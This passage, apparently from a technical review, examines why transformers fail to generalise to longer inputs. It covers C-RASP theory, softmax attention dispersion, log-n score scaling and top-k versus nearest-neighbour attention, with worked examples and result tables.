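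Sorting with duplicates has a C-RASP program for a fixed alphabet, since the algorithm above only counts symbols and compares the counts. In theory, it should therefore generalise even without position encoding, but the softmax network of Vasylenko and colleagues sorted no sequence of 128 tokens correctly. This result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes log-scaled scores and unlimited precision for most of the network's internal values, so that a difference of 1/i is always detectable. But it shows that the existence of a C-RASP program is a poor guide to how a network will perform at twice its training length in a particular experiment.

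### Few relevant tokens

A different theory concerns how many earlier tokens each output depends on. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) study tasks in which k tokens determine the answer and all others are random background. They prove that an idealised attention head generalises to longer inputs if k stays fixed as the input grows. The proof also requires the relevant tokens to be close together, in a sense built into the class of models.

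In their retrieval example, the network must find an earlier copy of the last k tokens and return the token that followed it. The two copies and the returned token make 2k + 1 relevant tokens, or five when k = 2. In their experiments on artificial tasks, networks generalised better when there were fewer relevant tokens, which agrees with the theory.

In reversal, each output token copies a single input token, which may be far away. Position coupling makes this distance irrelevant by giving matching input and output tokens the same position label. For L input tokens, a separator and the reversed output, the labels run 1, 2, …, L, 0, L, …, 2, 1. The network only has to find the token with the right label, so repeated symbols no longer matter. This does not conflict with the C-RASP result, because the labels supply the matching that the network would otherwise have to work out.

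Sorting does not meet the theory's condition. To output 7 next, a network must check that no unused smaller number remains anywhere in the input, so the number of relevant tokens grows with length. But the condition is only a sufficient one, so the theory does not imply that sorting must fail.

| Task | RASP-L | C-RASP | Few relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or reversal, no repeats | Short program | Program exists | Guarantee with matching labels |
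| Copying or reversal, repeats | No known program | Proof that no program exists | Guarantee with matching labels |
| Sorting, no repeats | One-line program | Program exists | Not covered |
| Sorting, repeats | Longer program needed | Program exists for a fixed alphabet | Not covered |

Golowich and colleagues also define success less strictly. They count a model as generalising from length L to a longer length if its average error at the longer length is below a chosen limit, even if it hasn't learned the exact function. A network with the four-token shortcut could therefore pass on random text and fail on repetitive text of the same length.

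### A guarantee for recall

*On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger result about recall for one architecture, which adds short filters that mix neighbouring tokens into the queries, keys and values before attention. One filter shifts every key one place to the right, so the position that holds a value carries the key of the token before it. A single layer can then match the query to that key and read the value.

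Li and colleagues prove that any network of this kind that solves single-query recall almost exactly at one length also solves it at other lengths, with an error bound that grows in proportion to the length. Let ε be the network's largest error at the training length L, and let Δ measure how easily the token vectors can be told apart. If ε/Δ is smaller than a certain constant divided by L, the error at any length L′ is at most R × L′ × ε/Δ, where R is another constant.

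The bound grows with the test length. If R were 1 and ε/Δ were 0.0001, the error would be at most 0.013 at 128 tokens and 0.10 at 1,024. At 65,536 tokens the bound would be 6.6, which is useless because the token vectors have length 1 and are never more than 2 apart. Every sufficiently accurate solution has the right attention pattern, but its remaining error at the training length limits the test lengths at which the bound is useful. This may also be why very long training helps after a network has reached 100% accuracy.

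One-layer networks trained on inputs of 128 tokens kept 100% accuracy up to 1,024 tokens in experiments with several queries per input, a setting the theorem does not strictly cover. The accuracy of the two-layer alternatives, including ordinary attention, fell sharply. Li and colleagues report the best of several runs.

### Tests of the theories

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks included eight algorithmic problems and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The networks generalised only on those 13. The researchers chose network settings partly by accuracy at lengths up to 100, so the results reflect some help from inputs longer than those used in training.

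Veitsman and colleagues tested ten tasks closer to recall and reversal. Six are kinds of retrieval, and the other four are forward and reverse copying, each with and without repeats. In small transformers with learned position vectors, trained on up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 150, the results matched the C-RASP predictions on every task. Here too, accuracy at 51 to 100 tokens guided the choice of settings.

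With RoPE, networks trained to copy or reverse distinct tokens did not generalise perfectly, although the theory suggests they should. Training networks to retrieve a single neighbouring token, then applying them repeatedly to write out the whole sequence, worked. This shows that suitable weights exist for RoPE, but not that training on the full task finds them.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on inputs of up to 100 tokens. At 101 to 200 tokens, the model was perfectly accurate on the six tasks that have C-RASP programs and made mistakes on the four that do not. Disabling its anti-induction heads reduced its accuracy on reversing distinct tokens to zero, while disabling its induction heads had no effect. The opposite was true for forward copying. These results are good evidence that the model uses the lookup algorithm, which accuracy alone could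 not show.

The main evidence against the RASP-L conjecture comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington. Cheng combined RASP-L operations automatically to generate 1,382 tasks on strings of 0s and 1s, and trained networks on 137 of them. Accuracy was almost 100% at the lengths used in training and close to zero at longer ones. If the conjecture held for all short RASP-L programs, the networks should have generalised on most of these tasks.

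However, the conjecture is about programs that compute the next token, while the programs in Cheng's thesis turn an input into an output of the same length. The network must write this output after the input, one token at a time, so it has to work out which input position belongs to each output position. The simplest program returns its input unchanged, which requires the network to copy a string of 0s and 1s. Zhou and colleagues had already predicted and found failure on that task. Cheng acknowledges that the method could not generate next-token programs.

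The training data were also limited to 10,000 examples per task, which the networks went through about 190 times, whereas Zhou and colleagues generated new examples throughout training. The training lengths are unclear. The methods section gives them as 21 to 30, but the results section describes lengths up to 20 as familiar and 21 to 30 as new.

Cheng inserted distinct words into the sequences as anchors, which should have helped networks track position despite the repeated symbols, but accuracy stayed near zero. Repetition probably does not fully explain the failures, though the small training set could still be a cause.

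The thesis also confirms that learning when to stop is a separate problem. In one task, the network had to find the most frequent symbol and repeat it once for each input token. At 41 to 50 tokens it never got the whole output right, but when Cheng fixed the output length in advance, accuracy rose to 93%. In MQMTAR the answer always has 12 tokens, so a network can learn when to stop from short examples. In reversal and sorting, the correct stopping point depends on the input length, and a network that writes every token correctly but then adds an extra one scores zero on exact match.

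## Dense attention and the thinning of weights over long inputs

Even when a softmax head gives the correct position the highest score, dispersion reduces that position's weight as the input grows. How soon this happens depends on the score gap between the correct position and the others, and on the number of competing positions.

### How large a lead the right token needs

Suppose one relevant token scores Δ higher than the other n − 1 visible tokens, which all have the same score z. Softmax gives the relevant token a weight of

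exp(z + Δ) / (exp(z + Δ) + (n − 1) exp(z)) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

The shared score z cancels, so the relevant token's weight depends only on the gap Δ and the input length. With a gap of 6.34, e^Δ is about 567, so the relevant token gets as much weight as about 567 distractors combined. A 64-token input has 63 distractors, while a 65,536-token input has 65,535.

| Visible tokens | Weight on the relevant token (gap 6.34) | Gap needed for 90% |
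|---|---|---|
| 64 | 90% | 6.34 |
| 512 | 53% | 8.43 |
| 4,096 | 12% | 10.51 |
| 65,536 | 0.9% | 13.29 |

For the weight to stay at p, the gap must be ln(n − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p)). Only the first term depends on length, so the gap has to grow like ln n, by about 0.69 each time the input doubles in length.

The score gap needed to keep attention on the relevant token grows slowly with input length. A head that had learned a gap of 12 would give that token 99.96% of the weight at 64 tokens and still 71% at 65,536. But on short sequences, widening the gap that far barely reduces the training loss. In the simplest case, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the weight p on the right token, widening the gap reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − p, which at 64 tokens is 0.1 for a gap of 6.34 and 0.0004 for a gap of 12. Training can continue to widen the gap, but very slowly, which may be one reason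 why networks that already score 100% at 64 tokens benefit from much more training.

A model can still answer correctly when the relevant token's weight is small, because the distractors' values may cancel out. Suppose the values are unrelated vectors of length 1 that average to zero. With a gap of 6.34 at 4,096 tokens, the relevant value contributes a vector of length 0.12, about nine times the length of the 0.014 vector that the distractors together typically contribute. Later layers can amplify this signal. At 65,536 tokens the ratio falls to about two, which helps to explain how softmax can still score 80% on recall at 256 times the training length. If the distractors all carry the same value, their contributions add up, and the relevant token is lost at much shorter input lengths.

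### The dispersion theorem and its premises

A similar result holds when distractors have different scores, as real ones do. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) assume that the scores always lie between two fixed limits. Let δ be the difference between these limits and θ the temperature, which divides the scores before softmax. Then every weight lies between e^(−δ/θ)/n and e^(δ/θ)/n. If δ and θ stay the same while n grows, all the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n.

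According to the theorem, a transformer's scores have such limits if its inputs come from a finite vocabulary and its layers are continuous functions. A finite set of input vectors fits inside a bounded region. A continuous feed-forward network maps this region to another bounded region, and attention averages the value vectors, so its outputs stay within the region they span. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits at every length, and so do their dot products. For any small ε, no token's attention weight can exceed ε once n is greater than e^(δ/θ)/ε.

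How well do these premises describe a trained model?

The theorem's premise that attention scores are bounded holds for most designs. In Memory Mosaics it holds by construction, since keys of length 1 and a bandwidth of h keep every score between −1/h² and 1/h². RoPE preserves it because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. ALiBi breaks it because its penalty grows without limit as distance increases. With a slope of 0.5 and otherwise equal scores, the current token keeps at least 39% of the weight however long the input is. But such a head avoids dispersion by giving distant tokens almost no weight, so it is little use for retrieving one of them. In a NAPE network, the theorem covers the half of the heads that have no position encoding.

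**Fixed temperature.** Ordinary softmax meets this premise, because its scaling does not change with length. The repairs described below work by dropping it.

The theorem requires the number of tokens that a head can see to grow without limit. If a head can see only the latest 128 tokens, the right token competes with at most 127 others. The heads in the length experiments can see the whole input, but every test is finite, so the theorem alone cannot predict when a network will fail.

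Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two versions of Gemma, a family of open language models from Google. The spread δ averaged 5.69 across the smaller model's attention heads, with a maximum of 14.78. In the larger model, the average was 5.82 and the maximum 32.74. The most weight that one token can receive falls to a half when the input reaches about e^δ tokens. That is about 300 tokens for a spread of 5.69, 2.6 million for 14.78 and 165 trillion for 32.74. The theorem applies at all three spreads, but it has no practical meaning at the largest. These lengths assume the best case, in which every distractor has the lowest possible score.

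Veličković and colleagues prove that dispersion must eventually cause errors in a single-head network that has to name the highest-ranked symbol in its input. Their proof compares an input made up entirely of the symbol b with one that also contains a single higher-ranked symbol, a. Once the weight on a is too small for the computer's number format to register, both inputs produce the same output, so at least one answer is wrong. For a gap of 6.34 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a precision of about 0.8%, this happens at around 73,000 tokens. Errors can begin far earlier, since the feed-forward network may misclassify a mixture long before it becomes numerically identical to another.

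### Representational collapse and over-squashing

Two related problems concern the network's final vectors rather than the weights of one head. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, call the first representational collapse. They compare a sequence with a copy that has its last token repeated once, and prove that the two sequences' final vectors at their last positions become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. The proof assumes bounded vectors and position information that fades to zero with distance.

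An attention head that weights all tokens equally can produce the same output for different long inputs because of rounding. Suppose the token 1 has the value 1 and the token 0 has the value 0, and compare two strings of the same length, one with all 1s except for a final 0 and the other with all 1s except for two final 0s. At 100 tokens, the averages are 0.990 and 0.980. At 2,000 tokens, they are 0.9995 and 0.9990, and bfloat16 rounds both to 1, so the network cannot respond differently to the two strings.

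Sorting contains this kind of pair. Suppose that, for the same input, one partial output ends in 3 3 and another in 3 3 3. The network may have to write another 3 in the first case and a different token in the second. For a softmax network without position encoding, the theorem implies that the two cases become indistinguishable at some length, though it does not give that length. ALiBi violates the theorem's assumption about position information, so the theorem does not determine whether the same is true of NAPE.

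Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors for two such strings of repeated digits shrank almost to machine precision at around 50 tokens. Varying the digits delayed this, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. They also asked Gemini 1.5, a leading model in 2024, for the last digit of a long run of 1s followed by a 0. It began to answer 1, incorrectly, at about 300 digits, but did considerably better when the 0 came first and the question was about the first digit.

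Over-squashing, the second problem, concerns how much a change to one input token can affect the final vector at the last position. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on this effect by summing the contributions of all routes from the token to the last position, each proportional to the product of the attention weights along it. In a four-layer network with 64 tokens, 45,760 routes lead to the last position from the first token, but only one leads there from the last token, because the causal mask lets information move only forwards. With infinitely many layers and some further assumptions, the final vector depends on the first token alone.

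This result is weaker evidence than the dispersion theorem because it treats attention weights as independent of the input and gives only an upper limit on a token's influence. A low limit proves that a token has little influence, but a high one does not prove that its information gets through. Vasylenko and colleagues also place a different emphasis on over-squashing, which for them means that the influence of distant tokens vanishes because it is spread over so many routes. In the analysis by Barbero and colleagues, the many routes give early tokens more chances to be preserved.

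Dispersion contributes to both problems, but removing it would not necessarily solve them. A head that counts symbols for sorting has to spread its weight over many tokens, so sharper attention would not help it.

### Multiplying the scores by log n

If the gap has to grow like log n, the obvious fix is to multiply the scores by log n. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) does this with SSMax, which multiplies each score by s log n before softmax, where s is learned separately for each head. The idea came from an experiment in which Nakanishi trained a 162-million-parameter language model on sequences of 1,024 tokens and let it learn a separate multiplier for every context size. The learned multipliers grew almost logarithmically with context size.

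In the worked example, SSMax changes the weight on the relevant token to

1 / (1 + (n − 1)n^(−sΔ))

As the input grows, the weight approaches 1 if sΔ > 1 and 0 if sΔ < 1. With s = 0.24, the multiplier is 1 at 64 tokens, so SSMax starts from the same 90% as ordinary softmax. With the original gap of 6.34, the weight rises to 96% at 512 tokens, 98.7% at 4,096 and 99.7% at 65,536. Scaling by log n is therefore enough for this gap, but not for a gap below 1/s, which is about 4.2. With a gap of 3.5, the weight falls from 34% at 64 tokens to 15% at 65,536.

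Nakanishi proves the corresponding result for unequal scores: as the input grows, the top token's weight approaches 1 if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1/s, and approaches 0 if all scores lie within 1/s of one another. This is consistent with the dispersion theorem because the temperature is no longer fixed. In the kernel view of Santos and colleagues, SSMax narrows the kernel as the memory fills up.

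Adding a constant b to the multiplier, making it s log n + b, slightly improved Nakanishi's training loss but worsened retrieval from long texts. The worked example suggests why. If half of the multiplier at 64 tokens comes from a constant, the multiplier at 4,096 tokens is only 1.5 instead of 2, and the weight is 77% instead of 98.7%. Vasylenko and colleagues include a constant of 1 in the SSMax baseline for their artificial tasks, so their results may understate what SSMax can do, although nobody has tested the two versions side by side on these tasks.

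In Nakanishi's retrieval test, a language model had to find a seven-digit number in a long text. The SSMax model was still fairly accurate at about ten times the training length, while the softmax model failed beyond short contexts. Dispersion may not explain the whole difference. Before the test, Nakanishi changed a RoPE setting by a factor of 50 without retraining, which alone made the softmax model worse at predicting text, even at short lengths.

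### Is log n the right rate?

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyse a simplified model in which the critical growth rate for the multiplier is log n. If the multiplier grows more slowly than this, all token vectors end up pointing in the same direction, and if it grows faster, each token attends only to itself. This result supports the scaling already used in YaRN, a method for extending the context of RoPE models, and in the Qwen language models.

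Other analyses arrive at √(log n) or a power of n. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) attributes these differences to the way the competing scores are distributed, and simple cases bear this out:

- If every distractor trails by the same gap, the multiplier must grow like log n, as in the worked example.
- If the scores are random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores stands about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. Its lead grows with length even without scaling, so a multiplier that grows like √(log n) is enough.
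- If the scores are spread evenly between two limits, longer inputs fill the space just below the top score. The lead over the runner-up shrinks like 1/n, and the multiplier must grow in proportion to n.

A single rule for all heads is unlikely to be ideal. Vasylenko and colleagues repeated Nakanishi's experiment in a language model of about 120 million parameters, but let every head learn its own multiplier at each position. The patterns differed widely between heads. A straight line in n had an R² of 0.12 (1 is a perfect fit), and a power of log n had 0.17. For the plain logarithm, they report an R² of −14. An ordinary least-squares fit with a free constant cannot have a negative R² on the data it was fitted to, so this figure probably reflects some restriction on the curve. It is poor evidence against the logarithm, but none of the three rules describes the heads well.

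The temperature can also depend on the scores. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) proposes a temperature roughly proportional to the average squared score divided by the average score, a rule that does not use length directly.

### Adaptive temperature

Veličković and colleagues also let the temperature depend on the scores, through the entropy of the attention weights. Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its weight, and is zero when one token has all of it. The simplest fix, lowering the temperature to zero, would give all the weight to the token with the highest score. On long inputs that is sometimes the wrong token, and the right one would then get no weight.

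They therefore collected cases in which the right token did not score highest and searched for the temperature that gave it the most weight. A polynomial fitted to these cases converts entropy into a temperature. The method applies it only when the entropy is above 0.5, and only to sharpen the weights. The method can be added to a trained network without changing the network's parameters.

With the printed coefficients, the repair multiplies the scores by at most about 2.4 and does not sharpen them above an entropy of roughly 6, which corresponds to weight spread evenly over about 400 tokens. In the worked example, the method would raise the relevant token's weight at 512 tokens from 53% to more than 99.9%. At 4,096 tokens the entropy is 7.7, so the weight would stay at 12%. Because the multiplier has a fixed maximum, the dispersion theorem still applies, as Veličković and colleagues acknowledge.

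Networks can also learn to use adaptive temperature. Gemma 2B fine-tuned with it on thirty textbook algorithms outperformed the ordinary version on nearly all of them. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, whose long inputs went beyond the range used to fit the polynomial.

### Max Retrieval

Veličković and colleagues designed the Max Retrieval task to test a single softmax attention head in isolation. The input is a set of items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes. The model must name the class of the item with the highest priority, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The model has one attention head between feed-forward networks and is trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. On sets of 16,384 items, the largest tested, accuracy is 12.4% with softmax and 14.0% with adaptive temperature.

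Vasylenko and colleagues tested other attention methods on the same task, with up to 4,096 items. In the table, α sets how readily α-entmax gives tokens zero weight, and γ is the power to which ASEntmax raises log n. The first two rows come from Veličković and colleagues.

| Accuracy (%) by number of items | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 22.6 |
| Softmax, adaptive temperature | 98.6 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 24.9 |
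| Softmax, θ = √d | 99.2 | 86.7 | 54.4 | 24.1 |
| Softmax, θ = 0.1 | 99.5 | 89.6 | 60.2 | 28.5 |
| Softmax, θ = 0.0004 | 99.2 | 89.4 | 71.4 | 43.4 |
| SSMax | 99.4 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 44.7 |
| Top-k softmax, k = 2 | 99.4 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 48.3 |
| Top-k softmax, k = 4 | 98.8 | 79.1 | 48.9 | 32.4 |
| α-entmax, α = 1.5 | 99.4 | 89.9 | 65.1 | 36.8 |
| α-entmax, α = 2 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 72.0 | 44.6 |
| α-entmax, α = 4 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 46.9 |
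| α-entmax, α = 16 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 82.8 | 53.4 |
| α-entmax, α = 32 | 99.4 | 91.5 | 72.6 | 41.7 |
| α-entmax, α = 64 | 99.1 | 88.7 | 64.6 | 28.1 |
| ASEntmax, γ = 1 | 99.5 | 93.1 | 76.2 | 44.5 |
| ASEntmax, γ = 2 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 81.4 | 55.1 |
| ASEntmax, γ = 3 | 99.6 | 96.0 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| ASEntmax, γ = 4 | 99.3 | 91.3 | 73.6 | 45.9 |

The first two rows of the table are averages over ten seeds, while the others give the score of the best run. This difference matters little for softmax at 4,096 items, where the best run with the standard temperature of √d reaches 24.1% and the ten-seed average is 22.6%.

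SSMax roughly doubles the accuracy of standard softmax at 4,096 items, but softmax with a very low fixed temperature does almost as well, at 43.4% against 44.7%. Most of the gain on this task therefore seems to come from sharper attention, and little from making the sharpness depend on length. In principle, the standard network could have reached the same sharpness by learning larger query and key weights. Veličković and colleagues prove that a large spread of scores requires large weights, which their training setup penalises.

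Dispersion cannot be the only cause of the decline. With k = 2, at most two items share the weight, yet accuracy falls from 99.4% to 48.3%. The task also becomes harder because the expected difference between the two highest priorities is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks from 0.059 with 16 items to 0.00024 with 4,096. A head whose scores rise in proportion to priority would need a multiplier about 240 times as large to keep the same gap between its top two scores. Over that range, log n only triples, while its cube grows 27-fold, which may be why ASEntmax does best with γ = 3.

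The best result, 62.7%, depends heavily on the choice of γ. With γ = 1, ASEntmax scores 44.5%, no better than SSMax. The table does not include softmax scaled by the cube of log n, so it cannot show how much of the remaining advantage comes from giving some tokens zero weight and how much from stronger scaling.

The two top-k rows suggest that, at 4,096 items, the networks still narrow the input down to a few good candidates but have lost almost all ability to choose between them. If a network always kept the k highest items but could not tell them apart, its best guess would be right 55% of the time for k = 2 and 38% for k = 4, allowing for items that share a class. The measured accuracies are slightly lower, at 48.3% and 32.4%.

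## Top-k and nearest-neighbour attention

If dispersion arises because too many positions share the weight, the simplest remedy is to let only a few of them have any. Top-k softmax attention does this with a fixed budget. For each query it finds the k highest scores, applies softmax to those scores alone, and gives every other position a weight of exactly zero. If Tᵢ is the set of selected positions, the weights are

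pᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (sum of exp(zᵢₘ) over all m in Tᵢ) for j in Tᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

Uniform nearest-neighbour attention selects the same k positions but averages their values with equal weights of 1/k, however much their scores differ.

In the earlier example, the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the values are 10, 20 and 30. With k = 2, both methods drop the third token. Top-k softmax gives the first two tokens weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and outputs 12.7, which is closer to the best match's value of 10 than the 14.2 from dense softmax. Uniform averaging outputs 15, which is further from 10 than the dense softmax output.

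A position that can see at most k tokens uses ordinary softmax. Most of the length experiments use k = 32. At the end of a 64-token input, the cutoff removes half of the visible tokens, but at the end of a 512-token input it removes 94%. The cutoff is therefore usually much less severe in training than in long tests.

### Attention as kernel regression

The kernel regression in Memory Mosaics uses the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a formula from 1964:

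v̂(q) = (K(k₁ − q)v₁ + … + K(kₙ − q)vₙ) / (K(k₁ − q) + … + K(kₙ − q))

The kernel K turns each key's distance from the query q into a weight. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents the estimator as a classical case of attention. A Gaussian kernel gives softmax attention, as in the Memory Mosaics example. Santos and colleagues add that truncating the Gaussian at the k-th nearest key gives top-k softmax. A flat kernel truncated at the same distance gives uniform averaging.

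This requires the k highest scores to belong to the k nearest keys. They do when all vectors have length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2kⱼ · q, which decreases as the score increases. The "top-k" attention of Vasylenko and colleagues and the "Gaussian kNN" of Santos and colleagues are therefore the same mechanism, but uniform kNN is different.

Top-k and nearest-neighbour attention can select different keys in an ordinary transformer, because key vectors can have different norms. For a query of (1, 0), the key (1, 0) is at distance 0 and has a dot product of 1, while the key (3, 0) is at distance 2 and has a dot product of 3. Top-k attention ranks the second key higher, although the first is nearer. In ALiBi heads, the penalty on positional distance also favours recent tokens.

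In the kernel view, a fixed k makes the kernel narrow as the memory fills up, because the k nearest keys lie closer and closer to the query. Narrowing the kernel at a suitable rate lets the estimator converge to the best possible prediction as data accumulate. But statisticians usually let k grow too, more slowly than the number of examples, so that noise in the stored values averages out. A fixed k seems reasonable for recall, which has no such noise because a single pair holds the answer. It suits sorting less well because the number of copies to count grows with the input. Other kernels fall smoothly to zero at a finite distance, and some of these lead to α-entmax.

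### Nearest-neighbour search is a different use of the idea

Engineers also use nearest-neighbour search to reduce the computation dense attention requires. They train a model with dense attention, then restrict its attention to the tokens likely to get most of the weight, aiming to reproduce the dense output, including its dispersion. A model can also use nearest-neighbour search to retrieve keys and values from an external store too large for its context, usually with an approximate method that can miss some of the true neighbours. In the length experiments, the network selects tokens during both training and testing, and only from the current sequence.

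*SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how far dropping tokens can move a head's output. If the dropped tokens held a share δ of the dense weight, the output changes by at most δ times the sum of the lengths of the longest dropped value vector and the sparse output. Suppose the right token's score exceeds every other score by the 6.34 used earlier, and no value vector is longer than 1. At 64 tokens, the top 32 hold 95% of the dense weight, so the output moves by at most 0.10. At 65,536 tokens, they hold 0.9%, and the bound is nearly 2, the largest change possible, so it guarantees almost nothing. At that length, a cutoff that helps retrieval has to change the dense output drastically, so it can't also approximate that output closely.

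Applying the cutoff only after training can greatly reduce retrieval accuracy. Shen and colleagues trained a language model of about a billion parameters with dense attention on 8,000-token texts. In a retrieval test at that length, the model found every hidden fact with dense attention but only 21.4% when attention was limited to 1,024 tokens. Their method selects whole blocks of tokens by the average of their keys, so some of these misses may come from the coarse selection rather than the cutoff.

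### The weight on the right token

With a gap of 6.34, softmax gives the right token 567 times the weight of each distractor. Top-k softmax with k = 32 keeps only 31 distractors, so the right token's weight is 567/598, or 95%, at any length, as long as it is selected. Uniform averaging over the 32 selected tokens gives it 1/32, or 3%.

In the last column of the table, the distractors' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 instead of all being the same. The right token scores 6.34 above their average. These figures are approximate.

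| Visible tokens | Dense softmax | Top-k softmax, k = 32 | Uniform, k = 32 | Top-k softmax, varied distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 90% | 95% | 3% | 87% |
| 512 | 53% | 95% | 3% | 70% |
| 4,096 | 12% | 95% | 3% | 52% |
| 65,536 | 0.9% | 95% | 3% | 33% |

Top-k softmax never attends to more than 31 distractors, so dilution by a growing number of them cannot explain why it fails on long inputs. As the last column shows, the 31 selected distractors have higher scores on longer inputs because there are more to choose from. Their scores rise slowly, though, and even at 65,536 tokens the right token has about 60 times the weight that dense softmax would give it under the same assumptions.

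Uniform averaging performs poorly on recall and reversal even at the training length of 64 tokens. For Memory Mosaics with k = 32, Santos and colleagues report mean scores of 4% on recall and 42% on reversal at that length. Sorting, which depends on counts, reaches 100% at 64 tokens but 0% at 128. Top-k softmax with the same k scores at least 99% on all three tasks at 64 tokens.

The 3% weight is probably only part of the problem. Under uniform averaging, a small change to a score leaves every weight at 1/k, so in a plain implementation the scores get no gradient from the task and the queries and keys can't be trained through them. Vasylenko and colleagues rule out k = 1 in top-k softmax for the same reason, but uniform averaging has this problem at every k.

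In another test, Santos and colleagues trained Memory Mosaics to work out the rules of invented languages from sample strings. More training data did not close the gap between top-k softmax and uniform averaging. With 1,000 examples, top-k softmax was 93.4% accurate and uniform averaging 84.6%. With 40,000 examples, the figures were 95.0% and 86.4%.

### What happens when k changes

Vasylenko and colleagues trained separate transformers with different values of k. The table gives the exact-match accuracy of their best runs, including runs on copying, which is like reversal but keeps the original order. The recall, copying and reversal networks use NAPE, while the sorting networks use no position encoding.

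| Task and budget | 64 tokens | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, k = 16 | 100 | 83.3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Reversal, k = 32 | 100 | 98.7 | 57.0 | 0 | – |
| Reversal, k = n/2 | 100 | 98.8 | 68.9 | 0 | – |
| Copying, k = 16 | 100 | 99.9 | 86.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Copying, k = 32 | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 26.7 | 0 |
| Sorting, k = 16 | 99.7 | 48.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Sorting, k = 32 | 100 | 92.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
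| Recall, k = 16 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 41.8 | 5.8 |
| Recall, k = 32 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 45.9 | 6.2 |

Two entries in the paper's summary table are misleading. The table shows top-k recall falling to 6.2% at 256 tokens, but the detailed results give that figure for 1,024 tokens, so the row appears to be shifted by one column. The table also compares the 92.5% for sorting with the 0% that softmax with NAPE scores at 128 tokens, although softmax without position encoding scores 97.6%.

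On reversal, raising k from 16 to 32 increases accuracy at 256 tokens from 0% to 57.0%. At 128 tokens, it cuts the error per token about fourteenfold, assuming independent errors. Setting k to half the length lets the network select 128 positions at 256 tokens, but accuracy rises only to 68.9%. Since these are single best runs, that 12-point gain could partly be luck. At 512 tokens, the network can select 256 positions but still reverses no sequence correctly.

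Increasing k with the input length also brings back some dilution. In the worked example with k = n/2, the right token's weight falls from 95% at 64 tokens to 69% at 512. The right token still receives most of the weight, so dilution is unlikely to account for the complete failure.

The opposite was true of Max Retrieval, where k = 2 did better than k = 4. That task has only one item to find, so every extra position is a distraction, while reversal evidently needs more of the sequence.

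### When the relevant set outgrows k

A head that attends to only 32 positions can't gather information from 100 tokens. If this is why top-k fails, raising k should delay the failure until inputs are longer, and increasing k fast enough with input length should prevent it.

Each output token in reversal copies a single input token, so k = 1 would be enough for the copying itself. The network also has to work out which token comes next, and it may do so by counting the tokens it has already written. A head that counts by averaging over the written tokens would miscount once there are more than k of them, because the average would then cover only k tokens. The same problem would affect the counts in sorting.

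The reversal results partly fit this account. If errors depended only on the share of tokens that a head can select, k = 32 at 256 tokens would have the same error per token as k = 16 at 128 tokens. Because the output is twice as long, accuracy would fall from 83.3% to 0.833², or 69%, which is not far from the measured 57.0%. Under the same assumption, however, k = n/2 would keep its error per token constant as inputs grow, so its accuracy would fall only from 98.8% at 128 tokens to 97.6% at 256. The measured figure is 68.9%. Something besides the limit on selected tokens must be causing errors, and the unfamiliar distances in long reversals are an obvious candidate.

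On associative recall, selecting a smaller share of the input does not explain the lower scores at longer lengths. A query needs the same small number of tokens at every length, and doubling k hardly changes the scores. The network can select the same share of the input with k = 16 at 256 tokens as with k = 32 at 512 tokens, but it scores 99.9% at 256 tokens and 45.9% at 512.

### When distractors push the target out

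A second explanation is that the target token drops in rank as inputs grow. If distractor scores are normally distributed, the highest of n scores rises with n, following the earlier formula σ√(2 ln n). Once 32 distractors outscore the target, top-k attention with k = 32 gives it no weight. Dense softmax would still give it some, so this failure is specific to a hard cutoff.

Suppose each distractor independently outscores the target with probability p. The target ranks first among 63 distractors at least 99% of the time only if p is at most about 1 in 6,300. At that rate, on average, one distractor outscores the target in an input of about 6,300 tokens, and 32 do in an input of about 200,000. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the extra distractors resemble the original ones. A head that reliably ranks the target first at 64 tokens should therefore still select it at 512.

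Similar keys don't change this much in MQMTAR. At 1,024 tokens, on average fewer than one other key starts with the same token as the queried key, and it takes 32 keys to push the target out. Recall collapses between 256 and 512 tokens, so the drop seems too early and too sudden for growing competition alone to explain. More likely, the scores change on long inputs, for example because earlier layers produce unfamiliar vectors.

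The Memory Mosaics results are also evidence against a fixed limit on what attention to 32 positions can achieve. With k = 32, mean recall accuracy is still 84% at 512 tokens and 68% at 1,024, compared with 45.9% and 6.2% for the best transformer. The task and k are the same, so much of the difference must come from the surrounding network or its training.

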